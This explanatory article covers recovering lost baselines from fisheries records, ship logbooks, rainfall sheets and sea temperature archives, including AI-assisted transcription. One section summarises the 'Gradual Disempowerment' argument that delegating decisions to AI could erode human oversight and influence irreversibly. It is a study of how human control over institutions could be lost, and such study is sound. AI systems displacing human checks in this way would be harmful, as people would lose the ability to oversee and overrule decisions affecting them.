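# Recovering lost baselines from archives, logbooks and proxy records

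## What is a lost baseline and why recover one?

A baseline is a description of an earlier state, used to measure later change. Without one, nobody can say how far a fish stock has fallen, or how much an office has changed since it bought its first computer. Baselines are often missing because few people saw any point in recording the earlier state while it was still ordinary.

In a one-page essay in *Trends in Ecology and Evolution* in 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists judges changes against the size and species mix of the stocks at the start of its career. By the time the next generation begins work, the stocks have shrunk further, and the shrunken stocks become the new reference. Pauly named this the shifting baseline syndrome, and it lets long declines go unnoticed.

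Suppose a stock loses 30 per cent of its fish during each scientific career. The first scientist sees it fall from 100 to 70, the second from 70 to 49, and the third from 49 to about 34. Each correctly reports a loss of 30 per cent over their own career, but the stock has lost about two thirds of its fish since the first scientist began work.

Pauly wrote the essay in a hurry. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, he recalls that another contributor had failed to deliver a page and the journal's editor needed something to fill it. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) reports that other publications had cited the essay 1,560 times by March 2023, and also identifies an older version of the idea. In 1903 H. C. Dannevig, who was in charge of fisheries investigations in Australia,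 reported fishers' answers when asked whether the supply of Murray cod, a large river fish, was the same as before or falling off. The answers changed steadily from younger to older fishers, and Dannevig took the pattern as a sign of where the stock was heading.

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages saw the state of their environment. Of 77 measures of perception, 64 showed a clear difference between ages, and in 55 of those 64 the older people held the higher baseline. This is good evidence that baselines differ with age, but weaker evidence of the syndrome, because every study questioned people at a single point in time and so can't show whether a population's idea of normal sinks over time. Older people may also misremember the past as richer than it was, and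 fisheries researchers who found no age gap may never have published. Alleway and colleagues add that there is little empirical work on why a whole society's baselines shift without anyone noticing.

### Why baselines go missing

Baselines are lost partly because monitoring tends to begin once somebody is worried, and by then much of the change has already happened. In *Setting temporal baselines for biodiversity*, Mihoub, Henle and colleagues (2017) collected the starting dates of wildlife monitoring schemes in Europe, which has some of the oldest in the world. About one in eight began before 1950, and half began in 1990 or later. Most started only after the main human pressures on wildlife had passed half of their present level, or had already peaked. Taking the first year of such a scheme as the baseline will understate the total loss, possibly by a great deal.

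The lag is longer at sea. Thurstan (2022) points out in *The potential of historical ecology to aid understanding of human–ocean interactions* that European fleets were fishing the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, from the sixteenth century, and scientists began studying marine life only after people had been altering it for centuries. Fishing technology also improved gradually throughout, so a steady catch could mean either a steady stock or a shrinking one that better boats were fishing more intensively.

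Recovering the missing part of a record can change decisions in either direction. Alleway and colleagues report that signs of heavy early fishing for snapper in eastern Australia gave researchers reason to reconstruct harvests up to 60 years before the starting point of the official stock assessment. For saltwater crocodiles in Australia's Northern Territory, old records pointed to a smaller loss than previously estimated. Population models had put the recovering animals at 1 to 2 per cent of their numbers before commercial hunting. Pooley (2018) recounts in *Descent with modification* that researchers then used explorers' publications, trade records and interviews with former hunters to arrive at 30 to 50 per cent. The government moved from total protection to allowing sustainable use.

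### Four kinds of evidence, three tests

Most of the evidence for lost baselines comes from documents and measurements that people made for other purposes. Naval officers kept weather notes in ships' logs to sail safely, and port officials counted landed fish to tax or trade them. Thurstan lists newspapers, menus, household accounts, paintings and nautical charts among the sources that marine researchers now use. A source's original purpose shapes what it contains. Chart-makers drew shallow coral reefs in fine detail because reefs sank ships, but they had no such reason to record harmless seabed.

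Human memory is a second source, and for many places the only one that covers the time before monitoring began. It includes what people who worked on the water or the land recall in interviews, and Indigenous knowledge, some of it handed down for thousands of years.

Where people left neither written records nor recollections of a quantity, researchers look for a proxy, something measurable that can stand in for it. In climate science the word has a narrower use. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Proxy climate record* applies it mainly to biological or geological structures of known age, such as tree rings, coral growth bands, polar ice and lake sediments, although it also allows for climate information taken from historical documents. The broader sense is more useful here. The price of fish in an old account book can be a proxy for their scarcity, just as the width of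 a tree ring can be a proxy for a warm summer. Both can mislead because something else may have affected them.

The last kind of evidence is the survey designed to be repeated, in which the surveyors recorded where and how they looked so that others could do the same. Although these surveys are the easiest evidence to use, they are also the hardest to find. The schemes for which Mihoub and colleagues had details lasted about 15 years on average, a short time given that people have been changing the landscape for centuries.

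The same three tests apply to all of this evidence, and the first is whether it survived. Paper rots, witnesses die and archivists throw most files away. Some things were never written down. Thurstan warns that species without commercial or cultural value are hard to trace, and that a species already rare when written records began may have gone unnoticed. A lack of records is therefore poor evidence that a species was absent from the sea.

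Data rescue is the work of turning paper or otherwise endangered records into data that researchers can use, before the records are lost. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, publishes guidelines on it. Many weather records from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and some from the twentieth, still exist only on paper, according to WMO (2024). WMO's *Data Rescue* page calls the work an "ongoing process". It continues after a logbook is scanned because a scan on an obsolete disk can become unreadable, so somebody has to keep moving the files to new media and formats.

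A surviving record is useful only if readers can understand it. A column of figures means little to someone who does not know the unit, the instrument or the place. Information about how, when, where and by whom a record was made is called its metadata. Pooley lists what a careful user should look for, starting with why somebody collected the data and for whom. Even dates can mislead. Britain dropped eleven days when it changed its calendar in September 1752, and Russia changed over only in 1918, so two observers who wrote down the same date may have made their observations on different days. Metadata also help with records that are legible but false. The Soviet Union and Japan falsified whale catches after the Second World War, and a reader could not detect this from the totals without knowing who reported them and what they stood to gain.

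The next test is comparability, or whether the old record and the present measurement describe the same thing. This test is the easiest to fail without noticing, since two numbers in the same unit look comparable. A species may disappear from the landing statistics because a regulation changed or buyers lost interest, even though it still lives in the same bay. South African forestry reports on fire contain some unusually long and short years because officials were changing the reporting period, and a long year will tend to include more fires simply because it covers more time. Categories also change. Ecologists recognised savanna as a single type of landscape only in the 1970s, as Pooley notes, and before that they studied its parts separately, under local names such as cerrado, miombo and mulga.

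Even an accurate and comparable record can cover too short a period. *Biodiversity isn't measured in tons* criticises the use of a single year as a fixed baseline, which is common in schemes that let developers compensate for damage to nature. If that year was unusually wet or followed a hard winter, those conditions skew every later comparison.

### Decisions that pass to AI systems

Institutions that hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) may be losing a baseline of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for why that could matter. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, which restrains whoever runs them. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers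 has to keep them reasonably willing, officials apply the law with some discretion, and police officers can refuse an order.

On this argument, both kinds of influence would weaken if AI systems took over the work, even if no machine sought power. Each firm or ministry replaces people because its rivals are doing so and because the machines are cheaper or faster. Firms that profit from the change can then press governments to permit more of it. Each step is small and makes sense to whoever takes it, but Kulveit and colleagues think that together the steps could cause an irreversible loss of human influence, and possibly human extinction.

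Other writers dispute this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out some mechanisms, and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The disagreement is hard to settle now, partly because there are too few measurements. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the systems they discuss have no external reference points, and they propose some indicators, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

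This indicator still needs a historical baseline, because the fraction was not quite zero before the current AI systems arrived. Trading algorithms, logistics software and product recommendation systems were already making choices. It is harder to establish what to count. To compute the fraction, an observer in 2040 would need to know which matters an organisation used to treat as decisions and who had the power to say no. That information is in procedure manuals, staffing tables and employees' memories, all of which change when the work does.

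Measuring AI delegation also requires defining it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how people hand tasks to AI programs that act on their behalf, defines delegation as transferring to a system the authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) holds that delegation also assigns responsibility, and with it accountability for the outcome, which distinguishes it from merely dividing a job into parts. A plain, fairly broad definition works best for tracking change over time: AI delegation means handing AI systems decisions, or steps in decisions, that people used to make. This definition includes steps because a program that ranks job applications has taken over part of the choice, even if a manager still picks from the top of the list.

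In an imaginary benefits office, thirty officials decide 600 applications a week. Each official has 20 files, or about two hours per file in a forty-hour week. Ten years later, an AI system drafts every decision and three officials approve the same 600, so each has 200 files and twelve minutes per file. Every file still carries a human signature, as the rules require, and an auditor who compares an old file with a new one will find the same form with the same box filled in.

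The case files do not hold the information needed to tell the two offices apart. A later observer would have to know who decided what, including whether the official weighed the evidence or only confirmed a draft. The observer would also need the number of staff, because the hours available limited how much weighing they could do. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar point about supervision. They borrow the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can effectively oversee, to ask how many AI agents a human expert can watch without tiring or missing errors. Finally, the observer would need the sign-off rules, which set out which named person or role must record approval before a decision takes effect. If the old office required two signatures on each refusal and the new one requires one signature on a batch of fifty, "approved" means something different in each office's files.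 The three tests apply to these records too, and a staffing table deleted in a reorganisation fails the first.

### A description of the past, and no more

Climate scientists mostly use a baseline to calculate change, which helps them avoid treating a recovered baseline as the state to which things ought to return. *AR6 WGI Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines a baseline period as the period from which one calculates differences. IPCC reports often use the years 1850 to 1900, which doesn't imply that the weather in those years was good or bad.

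In conservation, people shocked by present losses are especially tempted to imagine a "pristine" landscape that humans had never touched, and Alleway and colleagues describe the harm this has done. Often Indigenous communities had lived on the land and managed it for thousands of years, and colonial governments used the picture of untouched nature to justify taking it from them. Choosing a starting date also involves a judgement, because the comparison leaves out whatever happened before that date. The past was not always richer, either. *Historical ecology reveals the "surprising" direction and extent of shifting baselines*, a study of the Florida manatee, points out that baselines can also shift in the opposite direction, which would lead people to overestimate what has been lost.

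The same caution applies to offices. Kulveit and colleagues argue that existing institutions answer to human wishes to some degree and might stop doing so, but they state that they are not arguing that these institutions are ethical or just. The thirty officials in the imaginary benefits office may have been slow, inconsistent or prejudiced against some applicants, and the three officials and the machine that replaced them may be fairer. A record of how the thirty worked would let somebody check whether applicants are better off now and find out who, if anyone, can still overrule a refusal, but it would not show that the office should rehire the thirty.

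## How does a ship's logbook become climate data?

Officers kept logbooks so that others could later establish what had happened on a voyage and who was responsible. Denmark has required captains and first mates to keep ship journals since 1675, originally for legal and administrative reasons, according to the Danish National Archives' *Dive Into the Ocean Archive*. Officers recorded the weather alongside the events of the voyage. DocsTeach's *Log of the United States Ship Jamestown* reproduces a page from October 1880, when the American warship lay off Sitka, Alaska. The page has a weather table on the left and a record of the day's events, in which the officers on watch noted squalls, a fire drill and repairs to the main deck pump.

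Climate scientists mainly want the logbook's table of readings. Before they can use it, they have to turn the handwriting into numbers and work out when and where the crew took each reading.

### One page, four days

*Weather Rescue at Sea* (Teleti, Hawkins and Wilkinson, 2026) describes this process for 190 British Royal Navy logbooks. About 4,500 volunteers typed in the readings over 18 months on Zooniverse, a website where the public helps with research.

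A typical page, such as the one for HMS Tribune from 9 to 12 August 1863, covers four days. Each day has six sets of readings, taken four hours apart, with columns for air pressure, air temperature, sea surface temperature, wind direction and wind force. A full page holds up to 120 weather values. The Admiralty had issued a manual in 1859 on how to take the readings. Crews read air pressure from a mercury barometer and judged wind force by eye on the Beaufort scale, because the wind gauge the manual recommended was unreliable. Nobody can now tell how closely each crew followed the manual, and sea temperatures need further corrections for the way sailors collected the water.

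The hours in a logbook are easy to misread because naval officers wrote "12 a.m." for noon and "12 p.m." for midnight, the opposite of modern usage. Anyone who misses this moves the midday reading to the middle of the night and also puts it in the wrong place, since a ship making eight knots covers 96 nautical miles in twelve hours. The times are also local. Crews reset the ship's clock at noon each day, so by the next morning it could be several minutes out, depending on the course. Researchers have to convert every reading to one common time before they can compare it with readings from other oceans, because noon at 60 degrees west is four in the afternoon at Greenwich.

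The crew recorded the ship's latitude and longitude only once a day, at noon. In port they often wrote a place name instead, and some of these names are obscure, no longer in use, or shared by several places. Volunteers helped the researchers build a table that lists the latitude and longitude for each name, along with the country or region to tell identical names apart. The paper describes filling gaps at sea by interpolating along a straight line between known positions, but later states that the published dataset contains no interpolated positions. Anyone who needs exact locations would need to check whether the file they are using contains any.

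To catch typing mistakes, four volunteers transcribed the position, pressure and the two temperatures on each page, and six transcribed the wind. A full page of 120 weather values therefore took 576 typed entries. The project accepted a value if most volunteers had typed it, and left the field blank if they had all typed something different. Otherwise it took the nearest or first value, so the result of a two-two split could depend on who had typed first. Each value also has a confidence flag, the fraction of volunteers who typed it. If three of four typed 29.85 inches for the barometer, the flag is 0.75.

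The flag measures agreement between modern readers, so a value can get a perfect score even if the officer recorded it wrongly. Teleti and colleagues point out that if the officer misread the barometer or wrote down the wrong figure, the true value is lost. Four volunteers can also all read an 8 where the officer meant a 3.

Collecting more entries for each value would catch more of the volunteers' own mistakes, but it takes time. *Meteorological data rescue* (Lorrey, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar project that recovered 150,690 observations from the logs of 85 ships in the Southern Hemisphere. The project collected ten entries for each value in its first phase. After further tests on forms from New Zealand weather stations, the researchers concluded that eight were enough for a consensus with few errors. Weather Rescue at Sea used four for most of its columns.

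Both projects build on earlier work. CLIWOC, a European project, had assembled a database from logbooks of 1750 to 1850, and Old Weather then recruited many volunteers. One of the first logs its Arctic branch recovered was from the USS Jeannette, which got stuck in the ice north of the Bering Strait in 1879. Stone's *Decades of Detailed Weather Reports Pulled From Old Sailor's Logs* recounts that the crew kept recording the weather for nearly two years, until the ship sank. Old Weather also had to estimate positions missing from the logs. The notes to *USS Jamestown 1884 1885*, one of its transcribed logs, warn that the calculated positions differ from those the officers wrote down, and refer readers to the scanned pages.

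### What 255,000 records add

The finished dataset has more than 255,000 records from April 1861 to March 1865, most of them from 1863. Teleti and colleagues compared it with the International Comprehensive Ocean–Atmosphere Data Set (ICOADS), a large archive of marine weather observations. According to WMO's *Learning from the past to understand the future*, Old Weather and its sister projects are expected to contribute to ICOADS. The new dataset has nearly twice as many pressure readings as ICOADS for the same period. It also has about 11,000 air temperature readings a month, compared with about 9,000 in ICOADS.

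The air temperatures in the new dataset come from less than 2 per cent of the squares into which the researchers divided the ocean, compared with about 20 per cent for ICOADS. Naval ships followed the same routes and spent weeks in the same harbours. A single ship at anchor produces about 180 readings a month but adds very little to the coverage. The dataset is most valuable where ICOADS has few observations, as in the Sea of Japan and the South China Sea. Apart from converting the units, the researchers have left the readings uncorrected, so they need more work before anyone merges them with ICOADS.

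### Rebuilding a storm

Rescued pressure readings are especially useful for a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a modern forecasting model. The Twentieth Century Reanalysis estimates the weather worldwide at three-hour intervals back to 1836.

*Towards a more reliable historical reanalysis* (Slivinski, Compo and colleagues, 2019) describes how the third version of the Twentieth Century Reanalysis works. A forecasting model runs 80 slightly different simulations of the atmosphere forward by a few hours. The system then adjusts each simulation towards the pressure readings from that time and starts the next forecast from there. The average of the 80 is the best estimate of the weather, and the spread between them shows how uncertain it is. Pressure readings are the only observations used in this way, although researchers also supply the model with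 sea temperatures and sea ice.

A simplified example for a single place shows how much one barometer can matter. Suppose the forecasts average 980 hectopascals (hPa, the usual unit of air pressure) with a spread of 9, and a ship reads 960 with a likely error of 3. The weight of the reading depends on the squares of these uncertainties:

9² ÷ (9² + 3²) = 81 ÷ 90 = 0.9

The estimate therefore moves nine tenths of the way towards the ship's reading, to 962 hPa, and the spread shrinks from 9 hPa to about 3. If the forecasts had agreed to within 1 hPa, the same reading would have moved the estimate only a tenth of the way.

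The Jamestown's log supplied such a reading. In October 1880 one of the strongest storms on record in the Gulf of Alaska reached Sitka, and the crew recorded a pressure of 958 hPa and winds of force 12, the top of the Beaufort scale. Franke, Di Marco and colleagues (2017), in *The "Sitka Hurricane" in south-eastern Alaska in the year 1880*, looked for the storm in an older version of the reanalysis without the ship's readings. The nearest pressure reading in that version came from more than 1,000 kilometres to the south. The storm was missing from the average of its reconstructions of the atmosphere, although a few individual reconstructions had something like it. The third version includes the Jamestown's readings and, as Stone reports, produces a storm in the right place at the right time.

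Logbook observations are only part of the reason storms are better represented in the third version of the Twentieth Century Reanalysis. *Capturing More Than 100 Years of Storms in the Twentieth Century Reanalysis* (2018) attributes the improvement to extra observations, a newer and more detailed model, and improved methods. Slivinski and colleagues warn that an improvement can rarely be traced to one of these changes.

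*Rescuing historical weather observations improves quantification of severe windstorm risks* (Hawkins, Brohan and colleagues, 2023) separates the effect of adding readings from the effect of improving the method, for a storm that hit Ireland and Britain in February 1903. The existing reanalysis had no pressure readings from England or Wales on the morning of the storm. The researchers reran the same system with readings from 89 more locations, mostly from records that volunteers had transcribed. The estimated pressure at the storm's centre stayed at about 960 hPa, but the spread of the estimates fell from 9 hPa to 5 hPa. Improving the method then reduced the spread to 3 hPa.

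The highest winds in the new reconstructions were 15 to 20 per cent stronger. Wind damage rises roughly with the cube of wind speed, so this implies about 50 to 70 per cent more damage. The storm now ranks among the four worst for wind over land in England and Wales, compared with storms since 1950. It is missing from the baseline of any insurer whose records begin in that year. Very few of the readings came from ships, so the case supports rescuing pressure readings in general more than logbooks in particular.

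### Software that reads the tables

Teleti and colleagues estimate that at least several hundred thousand logbooks have yet to be transcribed. It is hard to recruit enough volunteers for the work. Philip Brohan of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, has used rainfall records from land stations to test whether AI can replace volunteers.

*Robot Rainfall Rescue* starts from 66,000 sheets that volunteers had already transcribed, so Brohan already had the correct values. Each sheet has ten years of monthly rainfall totals for one station. Brohan gave them to three small vision-language models, AI models that take an image and a written instruction and return text. Without special preparation, at least two of the three agreed on the correct value for about half of the entries, and on a wrong value for 5 to 10 per cent.

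Brohan then fine-tuned the models by training them further on 1,000 sheets with known values, or 1.5 per cent of the collection. This took between three and twelve hours per model on a single chip. Afterwards each model read about 95 per cent of the values correctly. Accepting only values on which at least two models agreed gave about 98 per cent correct and about 1 per cent wrong. Brohan estimates that a human volunteer reads about 97 per cent correctly.

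Voting works best when the readers make their mistakes independently. If each of three independent readers is right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that at least two are right is:

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.857 + 0.135 = 0.993

Independent readers would have failed on about 0.7 per cent of the values, but the models failed on about 2 per cent. This suggests that the models shared some errors. It isn't proof, because the published figures are rounded, and three independent readers who were each right 92 per cent of the time would also have reached 98 per cent.

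The cases where the models agreed on a wrong number are better evidence that their errors are not independent. At 95 per cent accuracy, two or more independent readers would be wrong about the same entry only 0.7 per cent of the time, and would still have to choose the same wrong number. The models agreed on a wrong number for about 1 per cent of entries. Some handwriting probably misleads every reader, human or machine. When the models agreed on wrong values before their training, Brohan had already suspected a "common-mode failure", in which one cause makes several models fail together.

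The same thing happens with ordinary text. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* describes a test on 10,060 words of English handwriting from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The main model got 139 words wrong, leaving aside capitals and punctuation. Comparing it with two other models exposed 106 of these errors, but all three made the same mistake on the other 33 words, so people who check only the disagreements would miss them. If the models had erred equally often and independently, we would expect all three to be wrong on far less than one word in the whole collection. In about a third of the shared errors, the models had corrected the writer's spelling, for example by changing "Mooss" to "Moose".

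Brohan's next project, *Auto Daily Rainfall*, dealt with 660,000 sheets from England and Wales, each with a year of daily readings from one station. This time there were no transcribed sheets to train on, so Brohan used a program to generate artificial pages with known numbers and fine-tuned five models on them. The models then read real sheets, and the values they agreed on became training examples for another round. Any error the models shared would have entered the training data as a correct answer. Brohan tested the models on 64 Irish sheets that had been transcribed by hand.

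| Values read correctly | SmolVLM | Gemma edge | Gemma-3 | Ministral | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32% | 39% | 21% | 62% | 46% |
| After artificial pages | 68% | 66% | 70% | 85% | 92% |
| After training on agreed values | 87% | 89% | 90% | 94% | 95% |

Every model improved in both rounds. A person supplied the test answers, so shared errors can't explain the improvement. The test was small, though, and the Irish sheets may be easier or harder to read than the English and Welsh ones.

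A correctly read sheet is still a grid of numbers without a location. *Auto Daily Rainfall QC* matched the daily sheets to the monthly records from the earlier volunteer project, which include each station's name and coordinates, and took the median of the five readings for each day. This produced 73 million daily rainfall values, roughly 30 per cent of the about 240 million that a full set of 660,000 sheets would hold. Part of the loss is deliberate, because the project merges duplicates and gives a sheet a location only if it closely matches a known station.

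*Quality control* describes two further checks for misread values. The first compares the sum of each month's daily values with the monthly total. Volunteers read those totals from different sheets, so a match is strong evidence that the daily values are right. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that any particular day is wrong. If 98 per cent of daily values were correct and the errors fell at random, only about 55 per cent of 30-day months would be free of errors (0.98³⁰), and the other 45 per cent would fail despite being mostly correct. In the second check, the project therefore compares the values in failed months with nearby stations' values for the same day, and restores those within the expected range. Brohan describes these checks as basic and advises users to do their own.

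### Why the accuracy figures differ

In *MeteoSaver v1.0*, Muheki, Vercruysse and colleagues (2026) tested their software on ten photographed sheets of temperature and rainfall readings from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It returned a value for at least 95 per cent of the daily temperatures, but a median of only 74 per cent matched a person's reading. The errors were mostly small, with a median average error of 0.3 °C.

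One likely reason for the gap is the method. MeteoSaver first finds the lines of the table and divides it into cells, then tries to read each one. If it misplaces the lines, its results will be wrong even if it reads every cell perfectly. Brohan's models take in the whole page at once and had extra training on a single type of form, whereas MeteoSaver is meant to handle tables and paper of many sizes and conditions. MeteoSaver is also older than its publication date suggests, because Muheki and colleagues submitted the paper in December 2024. Ten sheets are too few to tell how much each of these differences matters.

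Accuracy also depends on how many doubtful values a project discards. Van der Schee, Whan and colleagues (2026), in *Using Multimodal LLMs for Digitising Handwritten Climate Records*, reached up to 97 per cent accuracy at the Dutch weather service by rejecting readings that broke known physical relationships between weather variables, though this meant keeping a smaller share of the values.

Logbooks are harder to transcribe than rainfall sheets because they mix several kinds of measurement with ditto marks and place names, and have no monthly totals to check against. A ship in mid-ocean may also have no neighbour within hundreds of kilometres to compare readings with. In a paper accepted in January 2026, Teleti and colleagues wrote that software for reliably transcribing handwritten logbook tables was not yet available.

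In May, the Danish researchers Stendel, Kronegh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Three centuries of weather observations on board of Danish ships* that they had trained a machine-learning system on logbooks in the Danish National Archives. The logbooks fill more than 750 metres of shelves, and the researchers had 2.1 million images. Danish logbooks suit this approach unusually well. According to a project proposal on the website of ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, logbooks from different periods look much alike because Denmark was an absolute monarchy from 1660 to 1848. Even so, *ROPEWALK* (Stendel, 2024), an earlier progress report, described frequent early errors from varied handwriting and changing tables, and showed a page on which the software had misplaced the table's lines.

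The Danish National Archives now offer a website where anyone can search the journals, follow ships on a map and see weather data from the logs. The project is well beyond a trial, but Stendel and colleagues' summary gives no error rate, so it does not show whether the software is reliable in Teleti and colleagues' sense. People still check part of the output, including pupils in the final years of Danish primary school, who use a dedicated app. Historians who used AI to read about 100,000 pages of English port records also needed manual checks, according to the University of Southampton's *AI reads centuries-old handwriting to reveal Britain's vast historic shipping trade* (2026). The Danish system has so far worked only on printed tables, which came into use in the 1710s. The researchers have put off the older logbooks, in which officers described the weather in their own words.

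## What happens when instruments or definitions change?

A temperature reading copied correctly from a century-old logbook can still mislead, because people later changed how they measured. Climate scientists remove the resulting jumps and drifts from long records, a process they call homogenization. Sea temperature records show how this works and where it can go wrong. Oceans cover more than 70 per cent of the Earth's surface, and the planet has warmed by about 1.1 °C since the second half of the nineteenth century, so an error of two or three tenths of a degree in old sea readings matters a great deal.

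### Buckets and engine rooms

For most of the record, sailors hauled up a bucket of seawater and put a thermometer in it. Water standing on deck loses heat, largely through evaporation, so bucket readings tend to be too low. The size of the error depends on the bucket. In typical weather, a canvas bucket left on deck for three minutes gives a reading about 0.5 °C lower than a wooden one, according to Chan, Kent and colleagues in *Correcting datasets leads to more homogeneous early-twentieth-century sea surface warming*. They estimate that 94 per cent of the readings from 1908 to 1941 came from buckets. Crews on other ships measured the water drawn in to cool the engines, and these intake readings tend to be too high.

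During the Second World War, engine-room intakes abruptly became the main source of readings. An uncorrected average therefore shows the oceans warming suddenly in 1941 and cooling again after 1945, while land stations show no such bump. In 2021 Duo Chan and Peter Huybers proposed a simple measure of its size:

wartime anomaly = mean of 1941–45 − ½ × (mean of 1936–40 + mean of 1946–50)

Suppose the three successive five-year means were 0.00, 0.20 and −0.10 °C relative to some reference period. The midpoint of the first and last is −0.05 °C, so the wartime anomaly is 0.25 °C. The sea may really have been slightly warm, because 1940 and 1941 were El Niño years, which usually raise global temperatures. Chan and Huybers used reconstructions from different subsets of the measurements to estimate that the true anomaly was between −0.01 and 0.18 °C.

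HadSST, the sea temperature dataset of Britain's Met Office, was above that range. It consists of 200 versions of the record, each with a different plausible set of corrections, and in HadSST.4.1.1 the median version had a wartime anomaly of 0.21 °C. Sandford and Rayner (2026), in *Addressing the World War 2 Warm Anomaly in HadSST.4.2.0.0*, traced the excess to the assumed warm bias in wartime intake readings. Each version used a single worldwide value for this bias, drawn at random from between 0 and 0.5 °C. The smaller the value, the more excess warmth remained after correction (the correlation was −0.93), and every version with a value below 0.2 °C came out too warm.

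Little evidence supported the low figures. Most of the large studies of intake bias date from after 1960, when the bias was shrinking, and the few earlier estimates came from one ship or a handful. A comparison published in 1972 found an average bias of 0.3 °C, but with a spread of about ±0.9 °C. Sandford and Rayner therefore changed the range to 0.2–0.5 °C for all years before 1950. HadSST.4.2 combines this change with a correction to Japanese readings from the 1930s.

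| | HadSST.4.1.1 | HadSST.4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median wartime anomaly | 0.21 °C | 0.11 °C |
| Lowest and highest anomaly | −0.11 to 0.48 °C | −0.10 to 0.26 °C |
| Versions above the expected range | 106 | 31 |
| Versions within the expected range | 77 | 160 |
| Versions below the expected range | 17 | 9 |

The rise from 77 to 160 is weaker support than it looks, because Sandford and Rayner chose the new limits by asking which intake biases would put the anomaly in the expected range. Most versions were therefore bound to fall within it. The land stations provide better support because the correction didn't use them. Land temperatures dipped in 1942 and 1943, and the new HadSST has the same dip, which the old one lacked.

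### The missing tenths

The Japanese readings belong to the Kobe Collection, a set of ship observations in the ICOADS archive. ICOADS still sorts its data into "decks", named after the punched-card decks that once held them.

Chan, Kent and colleagues found the fault by comparing bucket readings that different groups of ships had taken within 300 kilometres and two days of each other. They had 6.1 million such pairs for 1908 to 1941, so a persistent difference between two groups is unlikely to come from real differences in water temperature. In the North Pacific, the Kobe readings averaged 0.07 °C above those of other ships until 1930, and 0.28 °C below them from 1935 to 1941.

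The digits after the decimal point were a clue to the cause. Until 1932, hardly any Kobe reading ends in .5. This pattern results from converting whole degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius and rounding to the nearest tenth. For example, 60, 61 and 62 °F become 15.6, 16.1 and 16.7 °C, and no whole Fahrenheit degree gives a value ending in .5. The conversion did little harm, because it rounded some readings up and others down. But from 1933 to 1941, almost all Kobe readings come from deck 118, which has only whole degrees Celsius.

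Whole degrees would also do little harm if somebody had rounded them to the nearest degree. The manual for deck 118 has survived, and its entry for sea temperature reads "1/10°C values are dropped and punched in whole °C". Whoever punched the cards in the 1960s had turned 18.9 into 18. If all ten final digits were equally common, the average loss was:

(0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.9) ÷ 10 = 0.45 °C

Sandford and Rayner add this amount to every sea temperature in the deck. COBE-SST3, a Japanese dataset, adds 0.5 °C, which would be correct if the original readings had been recorded much more finely than to tenths of a degree. Chan, Kent and colleagues expected an error of 0.46 °C from the pattern of digits in the older Kobe readings, but the comparison between ships gave a smaller one of 0.35 °C, give or take 0.07. They suggest that another difference between the decks may explain the gap.

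Researchers commonly check sea temperatures against air temperatures measured on ships at night. This comparison would not have exposed the fault, because the tenths of a degree had been dropped from the deck's air temperatures as well.

The error had distorted the temperature record off East Asia. With only the standard bucket corrections, the sea there seemed to have cooled by 0.06 °C between 1908 and 1941. After Chan, Kent and colleagues removed the differences between groups of ships, the record showed a warming of 0.34 °C, nearly the same as the 0.33 °C at nearby land stations. In HadSST.4.2, restoring the tenths raises the global average for the 1930s by about 0.1 °C. It also reduces the wartime anomaly, because the formula compares the war years partly with 1936 to 1940.

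Deck 119, from the 1950s and early 1960s, also has only whole degrees, but adding 0.45 °C to it would be a mistake. According to a 1989 Met Office note, somebody calculated these sea temperatures from the air temperature and the air-sea difference, recorded in half degrees, and then cut off the fraction. On average this makes the sea 0.25 °C too cold where it was warmer than the air, so Sandford and Rayner add 0.25 °C in those cases and subtract it where the sea was colder. Because the figures in the two decks look alike, only the surviving paperwork shows that they need different corrections.

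### A cold ocean from 1900 to 1930

Manuals have not yet explained a larger discrepancy between land and sea temperature records. In *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, Sippel, Kent and colleagues (2024) estimated the global average temperature twice, once from land stations alone and once from sea readings alone. They used a statistical model to estimate the average from only the places that had readings in a given month, and trained it on climate simulations, where the average is known exactly. The two estimates agree closely for most of the period since 1850, but between about 1900 and 1930 the sea-based estimate is colder by 0.26 °C on average.

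The difference could have been real, so the researchers tested several natural explanations:

- **Volcanoes and other outside influences.** They subtracted the estimated effect of these influences on temperature, and the cold period remained. The eruption of Krakatoa in 1883 cooled the 1880s, but in climate models its effect on the sea surface does not last for decades.
- **Natural swings in the climate.** They processed 602 climate simulations in the same way as the observations, leaving out the places without readings. The observed gap between land and sea was far outside the range that the simulations produced.
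- **Coasts.** In 99 coastal grid squares with both kinds of data, they compared 1901–1920 with 1871–1890. The changes in sea and land temperature differed significantly in every region, although the two lie side by side.
- **Natural archives.** Temperature reconstructions from proxies show no substantial global change between the same two periods. In the tropical oceans, they show cooling only in the western Atlantic.

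The first two tests rely on climate models, and Sippel and colleagues accept that all the models could be missing some process that makes land and sea temperatures diverge for decades. The coastal comparison and the proxies are valuable because they do not depend on the models in the same way. However, night-time air temperatures measured on ships also show a cold period, though it ends around 1915, so a fault in the way sailors handled buckets may not fully explain the cold sea temperatures.

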